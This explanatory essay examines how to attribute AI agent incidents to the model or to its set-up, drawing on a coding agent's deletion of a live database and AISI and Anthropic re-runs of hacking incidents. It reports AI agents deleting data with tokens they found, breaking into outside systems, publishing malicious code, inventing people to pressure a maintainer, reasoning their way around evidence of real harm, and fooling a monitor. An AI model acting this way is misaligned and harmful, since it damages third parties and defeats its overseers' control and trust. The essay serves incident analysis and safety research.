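On April 24, 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The company's founder described the event in a post on X (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*). The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes, when it found that some credentials did not match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud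 provider. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file and sent a single command. In nine seconds, the command deleted the volume, which held the live data, along with its backups.

Crane mostly blamed the two vendors. Cursor had advertised guardrails against destructive commands, but they didn't stop this one. Railway's API deleted volumes without asking for confirmation, and a token that Crane had created to manage web domains could also delete data. Crane put off the question of the model's responsibility, but argued that PocketOS had been using "the best model the industry sells". That answers the criticism that he bought a cheap model, but it doesn't show that Claude Opus 4.6 was less likely than its rivals to delete things without asking, because even the most capable model can be reckless.

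Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that a "rogue customer AI" with a fully privileged token had called an old endpoint (an address that accepts commands from other software) (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*). His wording places responsibility for the agent on the customer and for the token on whoever granted it. Abdelwahab conceded more on Railway's own blog, acknowledging in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the process for creating tokens made the broadest kind the easiest to pick, and that the endpoint deleted data immediately, although Railway's dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo the same action.

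Crane and Railway disagree about whether a narrower token was available. Crane wrote that every Railway token has full power. Abdelwahab said customers could limit a token to one project or one environment. Most of the limits he lists restrict where a token works, not what it can do, so a token for the live service's domains might still have been able to delete that service's data.

Public databases also give different causes. The OECD's AI-generated entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, names the agent's autonomous decision and doesn't mention the token or the endpoint. A report in the AI Incident Database describes a failure of security design at two vendors. Someone counting failures per model would attribute this one to Claude if they used the OECD entry, but probably not if they used the other report.

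Crane called the deletion "not only possible but inevitable", which overstates the role of the set-up. Deployment scripts relied on the same interface, and it deleted a volume only when a program sent the command. Before sending it, the agent made at least three choices: it tried to repair the mismatch by deleting something, it used a token that nobody had given it for that purpose, and it did not check which environment the volume served. A careful engineer would probably have stopped at one of these, but Railway's interface would have deleted the data just as quickly for any engineer who sent the command. The agent's choices therefore led to the command, and Railway's design accounts for much of the damage that followed. Nobody has published a test of whether another model in Cursor would have made the same choices.

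Railway later recovered the data, within 30 minutes of Cooper and Crane making contact, according to Cooper. The recovery matters a great deal to PocketOS's customers, but it should not change anyone's opinion of the model, which had sent the same command whether or not the data was later recovered.

### Why the agent's confession is weak evidence

When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it wrote, "I violated every principle I was given." It said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment, had not checked, and had acted without being asked. Crane presented this answer as the agent "on the record, in writing".

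The agent produced the text after the event, in reply to an angry customer. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out that language models generate text from patterns in their training data and the conversation, and can tell users what those users seem to want to hear. The model could read the earlier log, as any investigator could, but it had no dependable access to the process that had produced the command. If Cursor's software had dropped a warning before the text reached the model, the model would not have detected this and would probably have apologized anyway, so the apology does little to identify the cause.

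In the confession, the agent also admitted to breaking a rule that did not cover what it had done, which should make readers cautious. The rule it quoted forbids destructive *git* commands, which act on a project's version history. Deleting a storage volume is arguably worse, but it is not a git command.

Futurism notes that Crane's account relies heavily on this self-diagnosis, and the report in the AI Incident Database repeats the agent's claim that it had guessed. Wang, Alam and colleagues ignored agents' own accounts when deciding whether harm had occurred, because agents had misreported their actions in several of the incidents they studied. The confession can still suggest hypotheses. If the agent assumed that the deletion would stay within staging, its reasoning before the command may show this. Crane's post reproduces the command and the confession but not that reasoning.

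OpenAI gave a more complete explanation of a similar problem in July 2026, after users reported that GPT-5.6 had deleted their files. Willison (2026) quotes a statement by Thibault Sottiaux, who works on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The deletions mostly happened when users had given Codex full access without the usual protections. The model then tried to point the home folder setting to a temporary folder and deleted the real home folder by mistake. Sottiaux named both the open configuration and the model's error. The phrase "an honest mistake" describes the model's motive, and we can't infer from it how often other models make the same error.

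### Grok's instructions and upstream code

xAI twice explained extremist posts by its chatbot Grok in 2025 as faults in the material around the model. The first explanation, an altered system prompt behind Grok's remarks about an alleged white genocide in South Africa, is fairly convincing. According to xAI, someone made the change without authorization early on May 14, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The behavior started suddenly, concerned one subject and appeared whatever users had asked about, which is what a planted instruction would produce. A model with no such instruction has no obvious reason to answer a question about baseball with remarks about South Africa. xAI promised to publish its system prompts and to add checks on who could alter them.

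The second case is less clear. On July 8, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. Four days later, xAI apologized and blamed an update to code "upstream" of the bot. It said the update had been active for 16 hours and was "independent of the underlying language model". The old code added instructions that told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people, to match the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging.

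xAI said it had found these lines through experiments in which it removed parts of the instructions. This is better evidence than most companies offer, and it supports the claim that the posts would not have appeared without the update. But xAI was comparing Grok before and after a change, so in Mackie's terms its causal field contained only one model. Within that field the model can't be the answer, because it was there all along. A buyer would want to know whether other models, given the same three lines and the same hateful threads, would also have praised Hitler. The instructions are provocative, but nothing in them asks for that.

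Elon Musk, who owns xAI, had said on July 9 that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to please. He was describing a tendency of the model, which is compatible with xAI's later account, because a model that too readily copies the tone around it will do the most harm when its instructions tell it to copy that tone. Removing the lines from Grok's instructions stopped the posts but did not show whether Grok still had the tendency.

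### How much the surroundings change behavior

These cases each involve one model and one set-up. Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the effect of surroundings across many models and set-ups. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, April 2026) describes how they placed 23 models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in 11 invented situations with an opportunity for "unsanctioned behaviour", meaning acts that people would disapprove of. In one, an assistant chooses which messages a chief executive sees and can suppress a message that recommends shutting the assistant down. In another, a spam filter can misfile a security alert about AI.

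The team varied 12 features of each situation independently. They called six strategic because these features change what a goal-driven system would gain by misbehaving: a stated goal, a conflict between that goal and people's aims, a threat to the AI, human review of its actions, whether misbehavior would work, and whether its reasoning was private. The other six included instructions to avoid misaligned behavior, instructions about acting independently, irrelevant filler text, and the date.

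They collected 628,653 runs and fitted a logistic regression, which can be written as:

log-odds of unsanctioned behavior = *b* + *c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*₁₂

The baseline *b* depends on the combination of model and situation, and each *c* is the effect of one feature. AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* reports that a stated goal and a goal conflict each changed the odds by a factor of about 1.5. An increase of that size would raise a 1% rate to about 1.5%, or a 50% rate to 60%. Among the non-strategic features, the instructions about misaligned behavior and independence had the largest effects.

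To compare the two groups, Järviniemi and colleagues measured how much better the regression fitted the data with only the strategic features (*A*), only the others (*B*) or all twelve (*C*). The strategic share is (*A* − *B* + *C*)/(2*C*), which averages what the strategic features add on their own and what they add when the others are already included. This share was slightly over half overall and between 30% and 70% for most of the 17 models with conclusive data. It depends on which 12 features the team chose, so it doesn't measure how much real-world misbehavior is strategic.

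The regression also shows why nobody can divide a failure neatly into a part due to the configuration and a part due to the model. Suppose a fault in the retailer's set-up multiplies the odds of deletion by 1.5 for every model. A model that would otherwise delete the database in 2% of runs then deletes it in about 3%, and one that would otherwise delete it in 0.1% deletes it in 0.15%. The fault adds about 20 times as many deletions with the first model as with the second.

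Adding more filler text to the prompt made Anthropic's models misbehave more and Meta's less, and barely changed Google's. A company that blames a cluttered prompt for a failure may therefore be right about one developer's model and wrong about another's. Goal conflict had a particularly large effect on the Claude 4.5 models, but the team thought this might have an innocent explanation. In the situation that accounted for much of the result, the models often asked the user for clarification when they should have sent an urgent email.

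Järviniemi and colleagues also describe a bias that could mislead investigators of real incidents. Their first versions of the situations usually produced no misbehavior, so they revised them until some appeared. If researchers find a failing set-up this way and then change one feature, the failure rate will tend to fall even if the feature is irrelevant, because they picked the original partly because it happened to fail. To limit this, the team tested revisions on randomly chosen models and combinations of features. Investigations of real incidents have the same problem because they start from a case that went wrong. If the retailer narrows the key's access, reruns the task once and sees no deletion, it has learned very little. It first needs to know how often the agent deletes the database when it has the original key.

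The study is limited because the team had tuned the situations to produce misbehavior, some models showed signs of suspecting a test, and the newest models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, date from late 2025. AISI concludes in its summary that earlier examples of misbehavior partly reflect genuine misalignment. The paper's interpretation is more cautious and safer, because changes in behavior alone do not reveal how a model reaches its decisions.

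### Locating the responsible step in a failed run

Many AI systems combine several agents with different roles, and a failed run can contain dozens or hundreds of steps. Software engineers have developed automated tools that search the log for the agent or step at fault. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) reviews this work. One early project, MAST, sorted failures in more than 1,600 logs into 14 types and found that poor coordination and system design did as much harm as errors by individual models. This finding supports taking seriously the claim that the surrounding software caused a failure.

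The Who&When benchmark, published in 2025, tests whether a language model can identify what made a run fail. It contains 184 failed runs in which people have marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. The original study tried giving the model the whole log at once, going through it step by step, and repeatedly halving it. The best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step. Newer methods do better. One, AgentRx, has a model write rules that a correct run should obey, then checks every step against them. Still, in August 2026 Huo and colleagues described even the best models as only modestly accurate at finding the point of failure. In October, *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reported the highest step accuracy on Who&When among the methods it compared, but all of them were still much worse at naming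 the step than the agent.

This is difficult partly because a failed run may not have a single cause. A larger successor, Who&When Pro, avoids relying on people's opinions. *ReCast* (2026) reports that the creators of Who&When Pro inserted an error into a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed, which produced 12,326 failures with a known cause. Even so, *DeFA* (2026) reports that some of these runs have more than one acceptable answer. The artificial errors may also be easier to find than natural ones.

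Better accuracy alone would not show whether the model or the scaffold caused a failure. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the mistake as the earliest step whose error ultimately makes the system fail. In the retailer's case, a perfect tool might pick the step where the agent issued the deletion command. The model wrote that command, but the scaffold had already removed the line identifying the live machine. If the log records only what the agents wrote, the removal isn't a step, so the tool cannot pick it.

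The benchmarks cannot fill this gap either, because they reward a tool for finding the step, not for predicting what another model would have done there. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) reports that all 184 runs in the original Who&When used the same model, GPT-4o. In Who&When Pro, the researchers supplied the decisive error themselves, so its presence is not evidence of which model or scaffold would have produced it. If the step is correctly identified, the retailer does know where to intervene. It can restore the missing line just before the deletion command, or put a different model in the agent's place, and check whether the database is still deleted.

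## Re-running an incident to separate the model from its situation

An investigator can apply Kelley's questions to a real incident by running it again with a different model or in a changed situation. The investigator can make either change midway by restarting a model from a chosen point in the recorded transcript. Researchers call this *resampling*.

In 2026, AI agents attacked real people and companies during tests of the agents' hacking ability. AISI and Anthropic both re-ran incidents of this kind to separate the effect of the model from the effect of its situation. AISI's evidence is strongest on differences between models, and Anthropic's is strongest on what happens when the situation changes.

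### Seven models on one hacking test

From July 25 to 28, 2026, UK AISI ran a hacking exercise in which AI agents had to find a protected piece of data inside a simulated network. It deliberately allowed the agents internet access, switched off the filters that developers put on their public models, and did not tell the agents to avoid deceiving people. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models, and ten of the runs included unsanctioned acts against real people or organizations. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

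Early explanations concentrated on the set-up. AISI acknowledged that its own choices had enabled the behavior to some degree. Anthropic's first statement, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), called for a broader conversation about how to evaluate capable agents safely. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the failure common to this incident and those at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta was a lack of monitoring. These are fair criticisms, but open internet access and missing monitors applied to every model in AISI's test, and the models did not behave alike:

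| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned acts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

AISI traced GPT-5.6 Sol's acts to a single run, which leaves nine runs for Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also gives nine.

Suppose all seven models were equally likely to do this, so that the ten bad runs fell among the 122 at random. Writing C(*n*, *k*) for the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*, the chance that at least nine of the ten fell on Mythos 5 is:

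[79 × C(43, 9) + C(43, 10)] / C(122, 10) ≈ 0.0003

That is about 3 in 10,000. Mythos 5 was not suspected until after the runs, so the calculation should also include the chance that GPT-5.6 Sol would have stood out as much, which raises the figure to only about 4 in 10,000. Comparing those two models alone gives much weaker evidence. If they were equally dangerous, Mythos 5 would still account for at least nine of their ten bad runs about 2 times in 100.

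Even these figures imply too much confidence, because the calculation wrongly treats the runs as independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing the accounts and files it had created. Later agents found and used them. If Mythos 5's nine runs trace back to only three independent runs, the count becomes three out of four, and chance would produce a result at least that lopsided about one time in eight.

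The situation also varied somewhat between runs. In a number of them, AISI misconfigured the prompt, which led the agent to conclude wrongly that it couldn't solve the task without leaving the exercise. AISI also used two different simulated networks. If Mythos 5 got more than its share of the faulty prompts or the harder network, part of its record is due to the configuration. The faulty prompts can't explain everything, since some agents went out of bounds even with the instructions they needed to solve the task properly. But the July runs alone justify little more than a strong suspicion of Mythos 5.

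### A hundred simulated versions

AISI then ran a larger comparison. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 invented scenarios, each with a hacking exercise, a permitted target and a summary of earlier failed attempts. Another AI model, Claude Opus 5, simulated the outside world, so no agent touched a real system or found files left over from a real run. The team recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it stopped short, the main reason stated in its chain of thought.

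| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
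| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

In the re-run, Mythos 5 attacked about nine times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with about seven times as often in July. The two ratios are this close partly by luck, because July had so few bad runs, but the similarity makes shared accounts and faulty prompts much less likely to be the whole explanation. Since GPT-5.6 Sol was available and faced the same July test, most of Mythos 5's attempts meet the definition of a model-caused failure.

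The last column matters for deciding which models are safer. GPT-5.5 never delivered anything, but mostly because it ran into difficulties, so a more capable model with the same inclinations might have done so. Opus 4.8's rate may also be too low, because it filled its context window before the scenario ended in 153 of its 200 runs. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra attacked more often than either of the earlier OpenAI models, so newer models were not always safer.

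### Correcting the model's information

Mythos 5 had called the people it targeted "personas", so it may not have understood that they were real. Its scaffold may have made this worse. On long tasks, a scaffold periodically replaces the history with a summary so that the model can continue, which is called compaction. The summary in the original run described real people as if they were part of a simulation, so the mistake could persist after each compaction.

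Järviniemi and colleagues tested this by rewriting the summary. They took the transcript at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit its malicious code, replaced the misleading words with neutral ones, and added up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test and that the internet was real. In some runs the model continued its task, with simulated replies to its commands. In others the team interrupted it to ask whether continuing would hurt a real person.

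After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but its behavior did not change. With all 16 clarifications in place, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. The attack therefore can't have depended on bad information from the scaffold, at least from that point in the transcript.

When the team added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the attack continued in only 3 of 25 runs. Järviniemi and colleagues stress these three failures, and an agent that ignores such an instruction 12% of the time is alarming. But the fall from 25 to 3 is also evidence about the configuration, because it suggests that a plain prohibition, which AISI had not given in July, would have prevented many of the attacks. The restarts cannot show how well a prohibition would have worked at the start of a task, before the agent had settled on a plan.

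Six of the seven models compared, including Mythos 5, often continued the attack in circumstances where, when asked, they said it would harm a real person. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, which never attacked. When the team asked only whether the maintainer was real, a clear gap between answers and actions remained for just three models, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

The team also listed 15 bad arguments that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file in the project meant for an AI coding assistant, although plenty of human programmers use such assistants. In 12% it cited the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was artificial. It gave more of these arguments than less capable models did, so lack of ability isn't the reason. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", and note that every bad argument they observed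 favored carrying on. That pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because the maintainer was real, and a model that concluded so would usually have had good arguments available. The model's failure to act on its own correct answers is better evidence of motivated reasoning.

In a separate assessment in October, Anthropic called the behavior "a severe form of dishonesty", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagreed about why its successors did better.

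### Anthropic's first diagnosis

Anthropic had already changed its mind about a separate group of incidents. On July 30, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during exercises built by a testing partner. A fourth case turned up in August. In all four, Anthropic told the model in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it access.

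| Model | What else went wrong in the test | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Fictional instructions mentioned a software package that did not exist | Published a malicious package, which 15 outside systems installed, and used one company's leaked credentials |
| Internal research model | Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours | Broke into an unrelated company's system, then stopped |
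| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | The fictional target had nearly the same name as a real company | Took user data from the real company and, in one run, deleted an account |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | The model disabled its own target, and the command for giving up did not work | Broke into an outside system and read someone's personal information |

In July, Anthropic judged the three incidents it then knew about to be "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that runs a test.) It reasoned that the prompt had given the models false information, so they arguably had reason to think real systems were simulated. Anthropic still criticized how far Mythos 5 had gone, and it warned against drawing conclusions from three uncontrolled cases. But it was somewhat reassured that the research model, its most recent, had stopped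 when it recognized a real company.

Six weeks later, Anthropic withdrew the diagnosis. Its September assessment faulted the models themselves for biased reasoning, meaning that they read the evidence in whatever way justified continuing, and for recklessness, meaning that they kept pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. The misconfiguration was still a cause, and Anthropic still thought that isolating the exercises from the internet would have prevented all four incidents, but it had changed its view of how the models behaved once they were connected.

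### What Mythos 5 made of the evidence

Anthropic first checked whether Mythos 5 could recognize signs of the real internet. It showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of the model's commands from the incident, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. In its chain of thought during the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly treated such results as real in only 1% of cases. It attributed them to the simulation in 72% of cases and did not address the question in the other 27%.

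The contrast somewhat overstates the bias. The fresh copies had to answer a question that the model in the incident could ignore, and they lacked the prompt's false assurance that there was no internet access. A sensible reader with that assurance would discount the first few signs that the environment was real. Discounting them becomes harder to excuse as they accumulate, yet Mythos 5 became less likely to acknowledge that its actions might affect real systems. Anthropic paused the transcript at different points and asked the model about this possibility. At points shortly after the model had decided to publish the package, up to 88% of answers acknowledged it. The share fell to about 15% over the next couple of hundred actions, and later to almost nothing, including at the point where the model published.

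The next experiments tested whether Mythos 5's stated view of whether the target was real affected its actions. Anthropic added details that made the surroundings look more real or more artificial, then restarted the model from just before it committed to the plan. With the realistic details, the share of runs in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It still took steps outside the exercise in about 45% of runs, whichever details it saw. When it was restarted from an earlier point, that rate stayed between about 74% and 89% across the different details.

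This result is the clearest evidence against the July diagnosis. If Mythos 5 had attacked because it mistook the real internet for a simulation, then giving it reason to doubt that it was in a simulation should have made it attack less often. The result doesn't show that it knew the internet was real and lied, because a model that thinks the internet might be real could still carry on, on the chance that it isn't.

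When Anthropic inserted a line into the results stating that the machine was live on the public internet and not a replica, Mythos 5 never used its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to publish the package instead. Its behavior did respond to information about whether the machine was real, but only when that information was unambiguous, which it rarely is in real incidents.

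Anthropic also inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. How well it worked depended on how recently the model had seen it:

| Model turns between the reminder and the harmful step | Runs in which Mythos 5 stopped at once |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| One | 55% |
| Two | 45% |
| Three | 40% |
| No reminder given | 0% |

Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and found the same pattern in the two other incidents it studied closely. The effect complicates the defense that "the operator should have told it not to". The retailer's standing instructions might well have included a rule against deleting live data, and an agent several hundred steps into its work could still have stopped following it. An investigator who finds the rule in the log needs to check how long before the deletion it appeared before concluding that the operator had done enough or that the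 model had defied a recent order.

Other findings are weaker. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 27% of answers when Anthropic described them as private notes, compared with 13% otherwise. When Anthropic asked why it was continuing after such an admission, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or cut back only 7% of the time. Tools for reading the model's internal activity picked up signs that the environment was real in 19% of the 234 actions whose accompanying text called it simulated. These tools can produce false explanations, and Anthropic treats their results as inconclusive.

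### Similar break-ins with different causes

When asked whether the company it was attacking existed, Claude Opus 4.7 answered yes 89% of the time. But it also said 75% of the time that it had authorization, apparently because the site was reachable from the exercise and had the right name. When Anthropic asked who had given permission, it always acknowledged that nobody had.

The restarts confirm that permission was the deciding factor. The table gives the share of runs in which Opus 4.7 kept interacting with the real site, and the share in which it did more than read from it, for example by changing data or trying to bypass a login.

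| What Anthropic added | Any dealings with the site | More than reading |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% | 21% |
| A record showing that the business was years old | 67% | 17% |
| A notice on the site that access was not permitted | 23% | 2% |
| A message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

More evidence that the situation was real made almost no difference to Opus 4.7's behavior, as one would expect of a model that already accepted this, but doubts about authorization changed it a lot. Opus 4.7 failed to check whether it was allowed to attack, and a clear statement of scope in the original prompt would probably have prevented much of the damage. The configuration explains more of its behavior than of Mythos 5's, which in AISI's replays kept attacking a person whom its own summary described as real and unconnected to the test.

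The case of the internal research model shows the risk of judging a model by a single run. In July, Anthropic gave the model credit for stopping on its own. When Anthropic restarted it from the point where it had recognized the company and let it take up to ten more actions, it backed away in only 5.5% of runs. It might have stopped later in the other runs, but its original decision to stop was probably luck.

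However, part of this model's conduct did come from the test. It had lost its assigned target and had no permitted way to finish. Anthropic tried adding an instruction that it could end a broken task, without penalty, by giving a valid reason. With that instruction, the model quit within four turns every time when restarted at the moment its target disappeared, and within ten turns 40% of the time when restarted later, while it was debating whether the internet was real. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to abandon its task eight times, but a fault in Anthropic's harness prevented it. When an agent tries to stop and can't, the surrounding software deserves a large share of the responsibility, even though nothing in the software made the model break into someone else's system.

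### Putting other models in the same position

Anthropic also combined the two designs by giving other Claude models its recorded transcripts, cut off just before the harmful step, and letting each model take one turn. From the point where Mythos 5 had committed to publishing the package, Mythos 5 itself held back in about 23% of restarts, Mythos 5.1 in about 85%, and Opus 5 in all of them. Most of the other models held back in between half and two thirds.

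That would make Opus 5 look like the safest choice. But at the point where the internal research model had turned to its neighbors' systems, Opus 5 almost never held back, while the older Opus 4.6 held back about 85% of the time. Each ranking is correct for the situation it came from. Opus 5 seems to have a disposition with a narrow trigger, like Ralph and his dancing partner in McArthur's experiment, so comparing models in one situation can't establish which is safer in another.

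Restarts also tend to favor the substitute models. Investigators choose a transcript because the original model went wrong in it, and the other models inherit actions they might never have taken. Anthropic therefore built new simulated exercises that each model started from the beginning, with a misconfigured task whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. It counted the runs in which a model did at least one severely harmful thing, such as faking an identity or breaking into a third party's system. In 150 runs, Mythos 5 did so 82% of the time, Mythos 5.1 33% and Opus 5 31%.

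The difference is large enough to estimate roughly how much the model contributed. Replacing Mythos 5 with Mythos 5.1 would have reduced the harmful runs from 82 in 100 to 33, so about 60% of Mythos 5's failures count as model-caused. With Claude Sonnet 5, which had the lowest rate at 12%, the figure would be about 85%. The remaining failures count as background in each comparison, produced by an impossible task that caused even the safest model to fail in some runs.

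The rates did not fall steadily from older models to newer ones. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 had rates of 21% and 22%, lower than those of Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5 was an outlier compared with both earlier and later models.

A second exercise tested whether models would try to get past the boundaries of a restricted environment during ordinary programming work. Mythos 5 tried in 59% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none. Sonnet 4.6 tried more often than Mythos 5, in 70% of runs by Anthropic's own figures, although Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the worst model on this test too. The result matters to customers because they give agents this kind of programming work.

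### How far to trust the simulations

AISI and Anthropic both found that Mythos 5 behaved worst of the models they tested in simulated hacking exercises, but their results for the other models differ widely. Opus 5 misbehaved in 1% of AISI's runs and 31% of Anthropic's, and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and 33%. Part of the difference arises because AISI counted only attempts to deliver malicious code, while Anthropic also counted lesser acts. Part probably arises because the simulated opponent in Anthropic's exercises actively tried to draw out bad behavior. Neither set of figures estimates how often a customer would see such a failure.

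Both teams also relied on AI models to classify what had happened. AISI used Opus 5 to simulate the outside world and grade the results, although Opus 5 was one of the models under test. Anthropic's staff designed the graders and read many of the transcripts the graders flagged, but could not check everything. Anthropic has more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in any single rate. If a grader is too strict, it will usually be too strict in both conditions, so the difference between them will remain.

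A harder problem is that models sometimes notice that their environment is fake. In every harmful run in Anthropic's new exercises, Mythos 5 stated that something was artificial. In 76% of these runs it treated the whole environment as simulated, and in the other 24% it accepted that the machines were real but took the people for bots or actors. It was right this time, and if a model attacks only because it has correctly worked out that nobody can get hurt, the exercise exaggerates the danger. GPT-6 Astra's results are especially hard to interpret because in 89% of AISI's runs it stated that the results of its commands were fabricated.

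A model that suspects a test of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend, may also behave better than it otherwise would. Mythos 5 raised that suspicion in only 2% of AISI's runs, while the newer Claude models raised it much more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues decline to attribute the improvement to better alignment. The comparison between Mythos 5 and its successors is the weakest part of the evidence, but it isn't needed to attribute the July attacks to the model, because GPT-5.6 Sol provides a comparison from the same time. Mythos 5 also attacked real people on the internet, so its behavior in the simulations can't be dismissed as an artifact.

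### The search for a cause in training

Finding that a model was responsible doesn't explain how it came to behave that way. Anthropic searched the training data for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single root cause. Mild versions did occur in training, for instance when a model decided that breaking a rule was fine because no test would check. But they did not become more common as training went on, as they should have if training had consistently rewarded them. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts by reasoning, correctly, that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic suggests that models trained largely in simulations may tend to assume they are in one.

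Biased reasoning can't fully explain Mythos 5's record, either. On a test designed to provoke biased reasoning, scored from 1 to 10 with 10 the worst, Mythos 5 averaged about 4. Several older Claude models did worse, averaging up to nearly 6, yet the older models in the simulated hacking exercises caused severe harm much less often than Mythos 5.

The most informative training experiment compared versions of the same model. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 partly on tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason, and on those tasks rewarded it only for accepting failure. Anthropic trained a second version without those tasks and penalized it for asking unnecessary questions. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it. Anthropic now thinks it was a mistake to leave the tasks out. In a later experiment,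 training on more tasks of this general kind lowered the average score for biased reasoning to about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

This is an example of the link between convenience and risk that can defeat selection for safety. As with the retailer's agent, people preferred the version that asked fewer questions. The later experiment doesn't prove that the omitted tasks would have prevented the incidents, because it used a broader set of tasks than Anthropic had available at the time.

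### Why a model's stated beliefs are not enough

Anthropic attributed its July error to making strong claims about the model's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It had been rushing to disclose the incidents, and the chain of thought contained a ready explanation that happened to put most of the fault on the test. Anthropic has an interest in such an explanation, so its later reversal is more credible.

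Anthropic still trusts chains of thought and answers to questions more than its other methods, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. The experiments with edited transcripts suggest treating a stated belief more cautiously, as a hypothesis about why the model acted. An investigator can test the hypothesis by changing the evidence for the belief and seeing whether the action changes. Opus 4.7's claim to have authorization passed this test, since the model mostly stopped when the claim became untenable, but Mythos 5's claim to be in a simulation largely failed it.

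Järviniemi and colleagues at AISI similarly recommend that people who test models treat bad behavior as important evidence of misalignment even when the model says it is in a simulation. They cite an OpenAI finding that models expressed this suspicion in 0.76% of internal traffic that was not a test. If an agent deletes the retailer's database after reasoning that the data must be fake, that reasoning does not show that its surroundings misled it.

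Automated monitors can make the same mistake Anthropic did. When Anthropic gave the Mythos 5 transcript to a monitor that reviews agents' work afterwards, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because it accepted the model's reasoning that everything was simulated. With the chain of thought removed, it flagged about 50%. But removing the reasoning doesn't always help. The same monitor caught the internal research model only because that model had noticed the harm and described it. When the monitor could see only the commands and their results, it flagged nothing.

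## Judging the claim that it was a fluke

When neither the request nor the set-up seems to explain a failure, people often attribute it to chance. A single incident can't prove them wrong, because a failure that occurs once in ten runs looks the same the first time as one that occurs once in ten million. "Chance" can also mean three different things, and not all of them rule out a fault in the model.

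### Three meanings of chance

Chance may mean the randomness with which a model chooses its words. If the retailer's agent deletes the database in 2% of runs on identical input, the retailer was unlucky to get a deletion, but the 2% rate is still a property of the model.

A fluke may instead mean a rare coincidence of circumstances, such as a disk that fills up in the one week when the backups are broken. The coincidence explains why the loss happened that week and why it was so damaging. But the agent still responded to a full disk by deleting data it had not identified, and the unusual circumstances may only have triggered a strong disposition to do that.

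Finally, "fluke" may mean a one-off fault outside the model. Suppose an agent tells a server to delete one file, but a network error cuts the command short and the server deletes the whole folder. The error could have cut any model's command in the same place, so this is a background failure and chance is the right explanation. An investigator can check by comparing the command the model wrote with the one the server received. But an outside fault doesn't always clear the model. Anthropic's internal research model did not cause the automatic shutdown of its target, but it then broke into another company's system.

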